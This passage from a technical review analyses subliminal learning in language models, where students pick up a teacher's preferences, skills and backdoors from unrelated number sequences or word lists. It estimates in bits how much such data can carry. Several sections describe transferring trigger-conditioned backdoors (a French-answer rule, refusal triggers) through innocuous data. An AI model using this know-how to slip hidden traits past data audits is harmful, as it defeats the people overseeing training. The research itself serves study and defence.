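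2. They added this vector to the residual stream at every token in all but the outermost layers, and let the teacher continue number sequences at temperature 1.
3. The student was the same frozen model with a vector of zeros in the same layers. Only that vector could change.
4. One student trained on the tokens that the teacher had drawn. Another saw exactly the same sequences but trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.
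5. They compared each student's vector with the teacher's by cosine similarity.

This comparison produced the gap described earlier. A few hundred sequences were enough to recover the vector with probabilities, but tens of thousands were not enough with sampled tokens.

Removing the sampling noise determined how well the student did in the end, but it barely improved the first training step. Chen and colleagues computed the gradient, the direction of that step, under both methods. With enough data, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, and both had a similarly low cosine with the teacher's vector. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that sampled tokens give a noisier indication of which way to move.

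### Why the first step points the wrong way

Call the teacher's vector Δ. At one position in a sequence, let p be the base model's list of probabilities for the next token and p_T the teacher's. Let e be a list with a 1 for the token that the teacher drew and a 0 for every other token. The matrix J describes how strongly each entry of the vector affects each logit, the score from which the model computes a token's probability. The first step of sampled-token training moves the student's vector in the direction

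Jᵀ(e − p) = Jᵀ(p_T − p) + Jᵀ(e − p_T)

On the right, Jᵀ(p_T − p) depends on how the teacher's probabilities differ from the base model's. For a small vector, the difference p_T − p is approximately (diag(p) − ppᵀ)JΔ, where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. Averaged over many positions, this contribution becomes FΔ, with

F = average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

F is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how strongly a small change to the vector shows in the model's probabilities for numbers.

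The remaining piece, Jᵀ(e − p_T), is noise. It averages to zero, because the teacher draws each token with exactly the probability that p_T gives it. Its covariance, which describes its typical size in every direction, is the same expression as F with p_T in place of p. The teacher is close to the base model, so the two are nearly equal. Averaging over N independent tokens divides the covariance by N, and the whole step becomes

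g ≈ FΔ + noise, where the noise has covariance F/N

Training on probabilities replaces e with p_T, so the noise vanishes and FΔ remains.

More data therefore makes the first step a better estimate of FΔ, which is not the same as Δ. F has 3,584 eigenvectors, directions along which it only stretches or shrinks a vector, by a factor λ_i in direction i. Moving the steering vector in direction i changes the numbers noticeably if λ_i is large and hardly at all if it is small. If Δ has equal components in 100 of these directions, one with λ = 1 and the other 99 with λ = 0.01, then FΔ lies almost entirely along the first direction, and its cosine with Δ is only 0.2, however many tokens the student sees.

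*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* also derives that the student's first update is approximately F times the teacher's displacement, in this case for a small image classifier that learns from meaningless extra outputs of its teacher. The cosine between the update and the displacement predicted how much of the teacher's ability reached the student, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

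Chen and colleagues tested the relation by partly undoing F. They estimated F from 30,000 sequences written by the unsteered model and applied a softened inverse to the first gradient. The corrected gradient matched the teacher's vector much better for all five animals. This confirms the distortion, but someone without the vector couldn't use the method, because Chen and colleagues chose the strength of the correction by comparing the result with the known vector. The corrected gradient was still less accurate than ordinary training over many steps.

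### How further training amplifies the noise

Gradient descent takes many small steps, and its progress depends on visibility. If η is the learning rate, each step closes a fraction ηλ_i of the remaining gap in direction i. After k steps the student has closed the fraction

φ_i = 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^k

For a direction with ηλ = 0.1, φ is above 99.99% after 100 steps. For a direction one-hundredth as visible, φ is 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. Training slowly removes the distortion, starting with the most visible directions.

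With sampled tokens, the student doesn't close the gap to the teacher's true component δ_i. It closes the gap to δ_i plus an error, because the noise in the gradient also goes through the inverse of F. The gradient noise has variance λ_i/N in direction i. Dividing the noise by λ_i divides its variance by λ_i², which leaves

variance of the error = 1 / (N · λ_i)

A direction that is a hundred times less visible ends up with a hundred times the error variance. Early in training, the less visible directions have barely moved, so their errors are harmless. Later steps recover the rest of the teacher's vector but also add the largest errors.

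If the student closes a fraction φ of the gap δ in one direction, its expected squared error there is (1 − φ)²δ² + φ²/(Nλ). This is smallest at φ = s/(1 + s), where s = Nλδ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. The student should therefore close nearly the whole gap in a direction with s = 100, but only a fifth of it in a direction with s = 1/4. If it trains to convergence in the second case, its squared error is four times as large as if it had learned nothing in that direction. A single stopping point for the whole vector is therefore a compromise between directions.

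Chen and colleagues trained students on 500 to 16,000 sequences for the cat vector, each time for 1,000 steps. They measured the squared error relative to the size of the teacher's vector and averaged it over 64 groups of directions. A student that has learned nothing scores 1. With 500 sequences, the error was lowest after 100 steps, then rose to 2.756 by step 1,000. The best stopping step rose from 100 to 190, 330, 560 and 880 with successive doublings of the number of sequences.

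Students that trained on probabilities kept improving. With 500 sequences and 10,000 steps, one such student recovered 99% of the teacher's vector in the most visible group of directions and 77% in the least visible group. Its final vector had a cosine similarity of 0.969 with the vector that the formula for φ predicts, though the formula somewhat overestimated how fast the less visible directions would recover.

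The extra training steps preserve information because, in any one direction, signal and error grow by the same factor φ and their ratio stays the same. Someone who knew F could shrink the unreliable components afterwards and get a better estimate. The student's vector still gets worse because training gives a barely measurable direction as much weight as a clear one.

### More draws from the same prompts

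The noise comes from the teacher's random choice of tokens, so sampling more completions should help, even for the same prompts. Chen and colleagues compared adding new prompts with repeatedly sampling new completions for a fixed pool of 500 prompts, keeping the total number of completions the same. The two methods worked equally well.

This depends on the teacher sampling at random. Dong and colleagues used greedy generation, which would produce the same row each time a prompt is repeated.

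Chen and colleagues conclude that large datasets are needed more to suppress this noise than to reveal the trait. The experiment with probabilities partly supports this, since it shows that the numbers from a few hundred prompts respond to nearly every part of the vector. But sampled tokens also contain less information than probabilities do.

A better student could not find the missing precision in the sampled data. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, an unbiased estimate from N independent tokens cannot have a variance below 1/(Nλ_i), and gradient descent reaches exactly this error in the linear model. A method that uses outside knowledge, for example that the vector must be one of sixteen animal vectors, can do much better because it needs only 4 bits to identify the vector. Recovering the whole vector takes far more information than naming the animal, and more rows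 provide more of that information.

The ratio s also grows with the square of the vector's length, so doubling the steering strength helps as much as quadrupling the data. This may explain why *Subliminal Steering* recovered vectors well from 10,000 rows of sampled tokens. Morgulis and Hewitt used the greatest strength at which the teacher still produced valid rows, while Chen and colleagues deliberately kept theirs small. Compared with Qwen, Gemma-2-9B has more of each animal's vector in directions that hardly affect the numbers, and recovery was worse.

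These formulas treat the model as linear near its starting point, F as constant during training, and tokens as independent, although each number in a row depends on the ones before it. The good match with the predicted path suggests that these approximations are adequate for short vectors. They may fail for the vectors Blank and colleagues used to steer their teachers, which had lengths of 40 to 150 and were added at a single layer.

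Chen and colleagues' student also had unusual help, since it was given the layers that held the teacher's vector and had nothing else to learn. They did not test prompted teachers or students trained with LoRA, which can change the model in many more ways. The same noise should affect those students, but it is an open question whether it explains most of their need for data.

### From noise to bits

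Chen and colleagues give the size of the errors but don't convert it to bits. We derived the following conversion from their noise model, assuming a Gaussian prior. Before seeing any data, the receiver expects each component δ_i to be drawn independently from a bell curve centered on zero with variance σ_i².

The data give the receiver a noisy reading of each component, equal to δ_i plus an error with variance 1/(Nλ_i). Since the error is an average over many tokens, it is approximately Gaussian too. A Gaussian quantity with variance v has an entropy of ½ log2(2πe · v), measured on a continuous scale. Without knowledge of δ_i, the reading has variance σ_i² + 1/(Nλ_i). With knowledge of δ_i, only the error remains. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information, and adding up all directions gives

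I = ½ Σ log2(1 + N · λ_i · σ_i²)

Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise has the same form. The product Nλ_iσ_i² is the average signal-to-noise ratio in direction i, so each direction acts as a separate channel.

No one has published measurements of these ratios for every direction, so the values in the table are assumptions. The cosine is for the best possible estimate of the vector, assuming the vector has the same expected size in every direction.

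| Assumed signal-to-noise ratio | Cosine with the teacher's vector | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in all 3,584 directions | 0.71 | 1,792 bits |
| 100 in all 3,584 directions | 0.995 | about 11,900 bits |
| 100 in 100 directions, 0.01 in the rest | 0.19 | about 360 bits |

Each direction contributes half a bit at a ratio of 1 and 3.3 bits at a ratio of 100, which is enough to distinguish about ten levels. If every direction has a ratio of 100, the copy of the vector is nearly perfect and holds about 1.5 kilobytes. When only 100 directions are clearly visible, the other 3,484 add a total of 25 bits.

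These figures assume that the vector could be any the prior allows. Someone who chose a vector to encode a message might approach such rates. But if the teacher's vector is one of a few animal vectors, such as the one for cats, even an accurate copy of all 3,584 entries conveys only the few bits that identify the animal.

The logarithm limits how much information additional data can add. Doubling N changes 1 + s into 1 + 2s, which is less than twice as much, so each direction gains less than half a bit and the whole vector gains less than 1,792 bits (224 bytes). A million times as much data is about twenty doublings, which would add at most about 36,000 bits (4.5 kilobytes). To fit a million bits into 3,584 directions, each would have to hold 279 bits, which requires a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2^558, so a large message needs many visible directions.

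The formula is also consistent with the earlier ceiling of n · d bits. For a small vector, the KL divergence per token is ½ Σ λ_iδ_i² nats, so the signal-to-noise ratios in all directions add up to twice the total divergence in nats. While every ratio is far below 1, the logarithm is almost linear and the formula gives about n · d bits. Once the ratios exceed 1, it gives less, because further evidence adds less and less information about a component that the receiver has already estimated fairly well.

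If a vector produced the same divergence as Blank and colleagues' cat prompt, 0.141 nats per token, over 400,000 tokens, the ratios would add up to about 113,000. They yield the most information when spread evenly over the 3,584 directions, which gives each a ratio of about 31 and a total of 9,000 bits. The n · d ceiling for the same data is 81,000 bits, but a single vector has too few directions to carry most of that.

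A LoRA student with 20 million trainable parameters has more directions that can carry information. If the same divergence were spread evenly over all of them, the formula would give almost the full 81,000 bits. But each direction would then have a ratio of only 0.006, so the receiver would learn too little about each parameter to estimate any of them reliably. Adding directions without adding divergence can't raise the total above n · d.

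Some teachers seem to pass on more than a single vector can hold. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a single tuned vector matched a student on a new numerical skill when the inputs were familiar. On unfamiliar inputs, the vector explained only 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student.

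## A conditional rule passed through millions of rows of numbers

A conditional rule specifies a behaviour and when the model should show it, so it takes more bits than a simple preference. Security researchers call the rule a backdoor if the behaviour stays hidden until a trigger appears in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher the rule "answer in French if the prompt contains a female name, and otherwise in English". They tested whether students could learn it from number sequences, which contain neither names nor French.

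The main experiment used Qwen3.5-9B and ran as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the teacher on 2,509 questions and answers. The 226 questions with a female name had French answers, while the 226 with a male name and the 2,057 without a name had English ones. They used rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers only, which are the parts of the network that move information between tokens.
2. The teacher continued 200,000 prompts, each with three to nine integers between 0 and 1,000, at temperature 1.
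3. They discarded every answer that the unmodified model would have produced identically. Of the rest, they kept the half whose likelihood under the teacher most exceeded their likelihood under the base model. This left about 90,000 rows.
4. A fresh copy of Qwen, with the same kind of LoRA, trained for 16 passes on the teacher's next-token probabilities. These covered only the 29 tokens that can occur in a valid number sequence, so the student never saw a probability for a French word.
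5. They asked the student 400 new questions in each of seven conditions: no name, or a female or male name that was familiar from the teacher's training, new, or in a new question template. A language classifier counted the French answers.

They repeated the procedure three times, each with a new teacher. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with familiar female names, and the students on 23.5%. The students' rate was 20.2% for new female names and 17.3% for the new template, so the students had learned something more general than a list of names.

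The questions with male names or no name served as controls. A student that had drifted towards French in general would have answered these in French too, but none of the three students did at any point in training. The classifier flagged fewer than 0.1% of these answers as French, and all of those were false positives. Dubiński and colleagues do not describe a student trained on an unmodified teacher's numbers. This gap is small, since it is hard to see how ordinary numbers could teach a model to switch languages only for women's names. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and found that the untrained model gave no French answers in any condition.

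Counting French answers misses shifts too small to change the answer, so Dubiński and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of a French and an English reference answer. They measured how much more a female name favoured the French answer than a male name did. This gap averaged 42.1 for the teachers and 12.0 for the students. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, replacing a male name with a female one typically multiplied the student's odds of the French answer by about 160,000. The English answer usually remained more likely because its initial advantage was even larger.

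The students' French rates (15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%) varied more than their gaps (10.0, 10.5 and 15.6). A moderate difference in what the students had learned could therefore produce a large difference in their answers. The teachers also differed, and the strongest student had the strongest teacher.

### The same rule from sampled tokens

Dubiński and colleagues also trained one student on sampled tokens alone, using 4.5 million rows. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its best rate on familiar female names was 17.0% (68 of 400 questions), but two checkpoints later, at the end of training, the rate was 8.5% (34 of 400). The final rates for new names and the new template were similar, at 8.2% and 7.8%, and the student never used French when given a male name or no name.

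The rule probably started to transfer well before the first French answer. In other runs with sampled tokens, some students never answered in French, but their log-probabilities showed that female names made a French answer more likely.

It is tempting to conclude that sampling costs a factor of fifty, since 4.5 million is fifty times 90,000. But the two experiments differ in several other ways:

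| | Probability training | Sampled-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct rows | about 90,000 | 4.5 million |
| Teacher | rank-8 LoRA, attention layers | steering vector at one layer |
| Student | rank-8 LoRA, attention layers | rank-1 LoRA, all layer types |
| Students trained | 3 | 1 |
| French on familiar female names | 23.5% on average | 17.0% at best, 8.5% at the end |

The choice of LoRA configuration alone can determine whether the transfer works. When Dubiński and colleagues applied rank-8 LoRA to all layer types in both teacher and student, the French rate never exceeded 1.0%, even with probability training. Rank-1 LoRA on all layer types gave 3.5%. The sampled-token student used this weaker configuration, so the comparison may overstate how much sampling reduces transfer. The different teacher could bias the comparison in either direction, because nobody has measured how strongly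 each teacher's modification affects its numbers.

The paper also describes selecting rows by likelihood only for the smaller dataset. The factor of fifty is a ratio of distinct rows. The first students made 16 passes over 90,000 rows, so they processed about 1.4 million training examples, about a third of 4.5 million. None of the reported runs changes only the training method, so it is unknown how much extra data sampling requires for this rule.

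### Sixteen bits in 450 million

The number of bits needed to state the rule depends on what the receiver already knows. We assume that the receiver knows the rule's form, "use language L under condition C and otherwise English", and that there are 50 equally likely languages and 1,000 equally likely conditions. Picking the language takes log2(50), or 5.6 bits, and the condition takes log2(1000), or 10 bits, for a total of about 16 bits. A million possible conditions would raise the total to about 26 bits. These assumptions don't matter much, since even the full sentence "If the prompt contains a female name, answer in French; otherwise answer in English." has only 84 characters, or 672 bits at eight bits per character.

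The rule is this short because Qwen can already write French and tell female names from male ones, so the teacher only has to connect the two. In the sampled-token experiment, the teacher's only modification was one vector, added in the same way to every prompt. Because the vector doesn't depend on the name in the prompt, later layers must combine it with the model's existing distinction between female and male names. Feng and colleagues found that the LoRA teacher's modification was also simple. When they kept only the strongest direction in each of its LoRA matrices, the teacher still gave nearly all of its French answers, although it needed about three directions to preserve the full log-probability gap.

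By comparison, 4.5 million rows of ten three-digit numbers have a raw entropy of up to 450 million bits (56 megabytes), which is 28 million times the length of the rule.

The rule takes 16 bits, four times as many as a choice among sixteen animals. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, most animal preferences transferred with 40,000 rows. If the data needed grew in proportion to message length, 160,000 rows should have been enough for the rule, but the first French answer appeared after about twenty times that number. This comparison is rough because the models and training settings differ.

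The rows probably contained enough bits in total. At 40 tokens per row, the dataset has 180 million tokens, so the n · d ceiling would fall below 16 bits only if the teacher's divergence from the base model were less than about 0.00000009 bits per token. No one has published this teacher's divergence, but the estimate for the cat prompt was 0.2 bits per token, about two million times as much. But most of a teacher's divergence may be unrelated to names or French.

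### Why a short rule can be hard to see

A teacher could consist of an unmodified Qwen and a short program that checks every prompt for a female name. If the program finds one, it has Qwen's answer translated into French. Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. Number prompts contain no names, so this teacher's numbers have the same distribution as the base model's. The divergence d is therefore zero, and no amount of this data would reveal the rule, even though the rule is only 16 bits long.

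A fine-tuned teacher's digits reveal something about its training because the teacher uses the same weights for every task. Training that connects female names with French also changes the probabilities of digits. Training on those digits then changes the student's weights, and some of that change may affect how it responds to names. According to Cloud and colleagues' original theorem, as given in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student's first step points partly towards the teacher's change if that change affects the visible outputs. For a small image classifier, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive that the signal can reach the hidden task only through shared weights. Even if the outputs contain the information, the resulting update must point in a direction that affects the task.

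The overlap between the two tasks can be tiny. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a student to copy three meaningless extra outputs of a teacher that could recognize handwritten digits. At each step, they compared the student's update with the one that would most improve its digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the student still reached 55% accuracy on digits. When they removed the shared component from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance. The student still matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before, so its training loss did not show that it had not learned to recognize digits.

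Feng and colleagues found a similar result with the French rule. They trained students on the teacher's probabilities for 90,740 rows and varied the LoRA rank, which is the number of directions the student could change. Transfer was strongest at ranks 3 to 8 and weakened from rank 32 on. Students trained with full fine-tuning, which changes the original weights directly, showed no transfer, even though they fitted the teacher's probabilities as closely as the LoRA students did. With more freedom, a student has more ways to fit the numbers without learning the rule. They used only one teacher, so they couldn't tell whether the best rank depends on the rule or on the teacher's adapter. Transfer was still increasing when they stopped.

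In Chen and colleagues' noise model, the number of tokens needed to recover a component is inversely proportional to its visibility. This suggests that a rule that is a hundred times less visible needs a hundred times as much data, whatever its length. However, the model describes small steering vectors, and no one has measured the visibility of the French rule.

### Triggers that occur in the data

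*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested several triggers, using teachers that refused any request containing the trigger. In one version, the trigger was a set of common words such as "name", "difference" and "many". In the others, it was the invented word "BadMagic" or one of two five-digit numbers. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, in which the common words often occurred.

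| Student | Refusals, common words | Refusals, other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.0% | 10.5% to 17.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% | 6.5% to 11.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 85.5% | 41.5% to 46.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 56.5% | 17.0% to 27.0% |

The trigger made of common words transferred best in all four students, although it isn't the shortest. Picking three words from a list of 1,000 takes about 27 bits, while a five-digit number takes about 17. Each result comes from a single training run. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), which introduced this kind of trigger, traced most of the transfer to training prompts that contained exactly one of its words.

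When Mansurov and colleagues used number sequences instead, the common words lost their advantage. Gemma-4B refused 2.0% of requests with that trigger, but 35.0% of those with the number 86465. A numeric trigger may affect the teacher's numbers more than a word does, though the Qwen students showed no clear pattern of this kind.

With sampled numbers, no trigger raised refusals meaningfully above the base model's level. Mansurov and colleagues explain that such a rule leaves the teacher's outputs unchanged when the trigger is absent. That can't be strictly true of every backdoor, since the French rule did pass through numbers. They used only 3,000 rows and full fine-tuning, so their result is weak evidence against transfer in larger datasets.

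Students can also learn a behaviour without its condition. In *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, an informal report, Sudarsh Kunnavakkam and a colleague trained a Llama teacher to talk about owls if a prompt began with "mango". They then trained students on its answers to ordinary prompts without that word. The students named owls as their favourite animal more often than the controls did, but "mango" didn't strengthen the preference. The teacher had sometimes mentioned owls without the trigger, and the filter may have missed some hints. In the tests, the French teachers never answered in French without a female name, which may be why their students learned the condition too.

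Description length alone therefore doesn't predict how much data a student needs, even for a single preference. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 26,000 rows from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat in 87% of its answers with rank-1 LoRA, but in only 3% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did transfer the preference with 500,000 rows, and a preference for dogs took a million. They also transferred a preference for kangaroos by using rank-1 LoRA and tuning the learning rate. They say Cloud and colleagues had found that this preference didn't pass through numbers in the same model. The same method also transferred preferences for rabbits and frogs.

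## A new skill and an improved skill passed through unrelated text

The French rule only had to connect two things that Qwen could already do. A skill that the student lacks is harder to transmit, because the shared codebook has no entry for it and the data must specify it. Dubiński and colleagues tested one such skill and one that the student already had in a weak form. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as both teacher and student in each test.

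### A function that no text describes

The new skill was to predict the outputs of a tiny neural network with random weights. The network takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50, passes them through two layers of 16 artificial neurons, and returns four whole numbers, typically between −25 and 22. It has 420 parameters. Because they are random, nothing in Qwen's pretraining data could have described the function. The experiment ran as follows:

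1. They fine-tuned the teacher on 50,000 inputs with their correct outputs. These are less than 0.05% of the 104 million possible inputs, so the teacher had to generalize to do well on new ones.
2. The teacher extended lists of three words with further words, and answered requests from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. They kept 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers.
3. A filter discarded every row that contained a digit or a word from the prompt that describes the task.
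4. A fresh copy of Qwen trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. Even where the teacher wrote "apple", it might have given some probability to "seven". They therefore removed digits, number words and sign words such as "minus" from the probabilities as well, and rescaled the rest.
5. A second student trained on the same rows with the same settings, but only on the tokens that the teacher had drawn.

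They then tested both students on 3,000 new inputs. The main measure is R-squared (R²), the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The table also shows a linear fit, the best prediction from a weighted sum of the four inputs.

| Predictor | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average | 0.00 | 5.46 |
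| Linear fit | 0.27 | 4.48 |
| Student, sampled tokens | 0.00 | 5.88 |
| Student, probabilities | 0.38 | 3.73 |
| Teacher | 0.92 | 1.05 |

The student trained on sampled tokens did learn the answer format. Before training, Qwen replied with four numbers separated by commas for only 3 of the 3,000 inputs. Afterwards, both students did so every time. The format takes few bits to specify. If Qwen had a thousand equally likely ways to reply, picking one would take about 10 bits. Some of those bits may not have come from the teacher's special training, since the word lists in the carrier data also consist of items separated by commas. Ordinary word lists could not have taught the student the function, but they could have taught it some of the format. Training a student on word lists from an unmodified Qwen would show how much, but Dubiński and colleagues report no such control for this task.

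Unlike the two experiments with the French rule, this comparison changes only the training method, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.00 is due to the use of probabilities. The score of 0.00 doesn't show that the sampled tokens lacked the information. Both students made 20 passes over the data, and Chen and colleagues found that long training on sampled tokens can amplify noise, so a shorter run might have done better. A student with an R² of 0 may also have learned something. Predictions that vary as much as the correct outputs and have a correlation of 0.5 with them score exactly 0, because their errors are too large.

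The result of 0.38 is the best of three. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other random networks, and the students trained on probabilities scored only 0.21 and 0.25, compared with 0.27 and 0.26 for the linear fits. The average over all three students is 0.28, hardly more than a linear formula would give. But in each network, the student beat the linear fit on the second output, which a linear formula predicts poorly. The best student scored 0.31 on this output, and the linear fit scored 0.08. So some of the nonlinear part of the function seems to have passed each time. The teachers scored between 0.92 and 0.94, so differences in their skill don't explain why one student did so much better.

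### The size of the function in bits

The random network has 420 parameters, so at 8 bits each it takes 420 × 8 = 3,360 bits, or 420 bytes. The 8-bit precision is assumed, but it is probably sufficient because the outputs are rounded to whole numbers. A more careful count would change the total only slightly. It would add a few dozen bits for the scaling of the four outputs and subtract about 44 bits per layer, because reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the function unchanged.

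Computers usually draw random weights from a generator that starts from a short number, called a seed. A receiver with the same generator would need far less information, because it could rebuild all 420 parameters from a 32-bit seed. Qwen can't run such a generator inside its weights, so it can't use the seed as a short description of the function.

The linear fit captures part of the function in 160 bits (16 weights and 4 constants at 8 bits each) and scores 0.27. A student that scores 0.38 may therefore have received only a few hundred of the 3,360 bits, although no one has measured this.

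The carrier data could probably have carried the whole function. If each of the 260,000 rows has 30 tokens (an assumption), the dataset has 7.8 million tokens, and the n · d ceiling reaches 3,360 bits at a divergence of 0.0004 bits per token. The cat prompt produced about 500 times that divergence. But here too, much of the divergence may be common to all teachers of this kind. Scoring one teacher's word lists under another of the three teachers would show how much of it depends on the particular function.

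Even direct teaching takes far more data than the size of the function. The 50,000 training examples contain 200,000 outputs with about 48 possible values each, so they hold up to 1.1 million bits, more than 300 times the size of the function. The teacher needed all 50,000 examples to score above 0.90 (half as many were enough with LoRA on all layer types). A student that learns from word lists has the same inefficiency and also has to learn the function through its side effects on words.

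### From R² to bits per output

R² can be converted into bits if we assume that the outputs and the prediction errors follow bell curves. Suppose an output varies with variance v. After a prediction with a score of R², the remaining errors have variance v(1 − R²). By the entropy formula already used for steering vectors, the prediction reduces the entropy by

½ log2( 1 / (1 − R²) )

This is also the least information that predictions with that score can contain about an output with a bell-shaped distribution. It is about 0.35 bits per output for the best student, 1.8 bits for its teacher, and 0.23 bits for the linear fit. For the students of the other two networks, it is about 0.17 and 0.21 bits per output.

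These figures describe single answers, and their sum isn't the number of bits the student has learned about the function. The 3,000 test inputs have 12,000 outputs. At 0.35 bits per output, the total would be about 4,100 bits, more than it takes to write down the whole network. Over all 104 million inputs, it would be about 144 million bits.

A few bits can determine many answers, because every answer comes from the same weights. Suppose a secret rule multiplies any number by one of sixteen possible multipliers. Four bits identify the multiplier, and knowing it is enough to answer an unlimited number of questions. A score can also understate how many bits a student holds. A student that knew the first two layers of weights exactly, but had no last layer, would hold most of the function's bits and still score 0.

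### Letter counting

Qwen can count letters, but it does so badly. For each question in the second experiment, it had to count how often a certain letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 dictionary words, many of them obscure. The correct answers in the test are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so random guesses would be right 9% of the time. Qwen got 27.3% right when it had to reply with just the number.

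Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher on 39,600 counting questions with their answers. The teacher then answered 11,000 Alpaca instructions, and a filter removed everything that mentioned letter counting or spelling. The student trained on the remaining answers for three passes, using only the sampled tokens.

| LoRA in teacher and student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
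| All layer types | 97.6% | 44.1% |
| Attention layers only | 95.2% | 59.8% |

A control student trained on an unmodified Qwen's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%, so training on Alpaca answers alone doesn't improve counting. With eleven equally likely counts, Fano's inequality gives figures comparable to the bits per output above. Qwen's original answers contain at least 0.2 bits about the correct count, the better student's at least 1.2, and its teacher's at least 3.0.

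The random-network experiment is a fairly close comparison. Like the counting student, its second student learned from sampled tokens and used the same kind of LoRA on the attention layers. It trained on 10,000 Alpaca answers plus 250,000 word lists and made no measurable gain on the function, while the counting student gained 32.5 percentage points from 11,000 answers. The learning rate, number of passes and filters differed, but the results fit the idea that improving an existing skill takes a much shorter message than adding a new one.

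There is direct evidence that language models encode letter counts that they fail to output. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a single word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than random guessing, but linear classifiers could read the counts from their internal activations. A few components in the last layers then lowered the probability of the right answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces a similar failure to one component that replaces a correct count with a fixed wrong one, though its analysis of model internals uses only one prompt per condition.

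If the same happens in the larger Qwen model, the teacher's answers only have to weaken the components that interfere. Choosing one component out of a thousand takes 10 bits. But both papers studied smaller, older models. Datta and colleagues also used single words, while Dubiński and colleagues' task requires the model to add up counts over about a dozen words.

Nemotron-3-Nano, a model of different origin, did not learn to count when Dubiński and colleagues trained it on the same answers from the Qwen teacher. Its accuracy was 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. Direct training on counting questions raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the task. The usual explanation is that the signal depends on the quirks of one model's weights. Another possibility is that Nemotron, which started near random guessing, had no partial skill for the text to strengthen.

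### Mathematics through numbers

Dong and colleagues found that carrier data consisting only of numbers improved students' mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. This teacher then continued number sequences, and they trained fresh students on the results. Students trained on more rows scored higher on both new GSM8K problems and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

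They also trained two kinds of control teachers, one on solutions in which random numbers had replaced the real ones and the other on correct solutions attached to the wrong problems. Students trained on number sequences from these teachers had much smaller score gains. The improvement therefore depended on training the teacher with correct solutions to the right problems, not just on how GSM8K solutions look.

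The controls don't establish what the students learned. A teacher trained on nonsense arithmetic may become worse at mathematics, and students trained on its numbers could become worse too. This could cancel out a gain from a better answer format. Dong and colleagues warn that leftover answer-format habits may contribute, and they don't claim that reasoning ability transferred cleanly.

Another of Dong and colleagues' results suggests that answer format strongly affects scores in their tests. Students trained on 1,000 to 4,000 worked solutions solved only 15% to 20% of new mathematics problems, and so did the controls. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same Qwen model solves 76% of GSM8K problems without further training. The tests may not be directly comparable, but the low scores suggest that Dong and colleagues' scoring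 rejected many answers from a model that could solve the problems. If so, a student could improve its score just by presenting its answers differently.

### Switching on mathematical ability with a few hundred bits

Morris and colleagues raised this model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which they combined with fixed random matrices to adjust the model's weights. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take 208 bits, or 26 bytes. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which it tries a problem and receives a reward for a correct final answer. They suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers.

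When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, accuracy reached only 83%. In general, imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. They argue that a model trained to imitate text has to absorb all its details, because it gets no signal about which ones matter. The problem is more extreme for a subliminal-learning student, since nearly all the details of a number sequence are irrelevant to mathematics.

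Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the amount of information directly. They define a task's complexity for a given model as the length of the shortest program that makes the model reach a certain score. The length includes any compressed prompt, training examples or new weights in the program, but not the model or standard software. No one can compute the shortest program exactly, so each program they found gives an upper limit on the task's complexity. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. No unadapted model they tested on these problems had scored above 29.6%.

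By this measure, 4,358 bits can unlock most of a model's ability in school mathematics, while the random network with 420 parameters takes 3,360 bits to describe. The two messages are about the same length, although mathematics is by far the richer skill, because pretraining had already supplied nearly all of the mathematical ability. A gain in mathematics from number sequences is therefore no evidence that the numbers carried mathematical knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that models with instruction training need even less. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought these models little improvement, though their training had already included GSM8K data.

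### What prompts and steering vectors can reproduce

If the carrier data only selected an existing ability, a short instruction might do the same. Dubiński and colleagues tried several system prompts for letter counting. The best one, an instruction to scan the text silently, one character at a time, and keep a running tally, raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.3% to 29.8%, far below the student's 59.8%. Worked examples in the prompt made Qwen less accurate.

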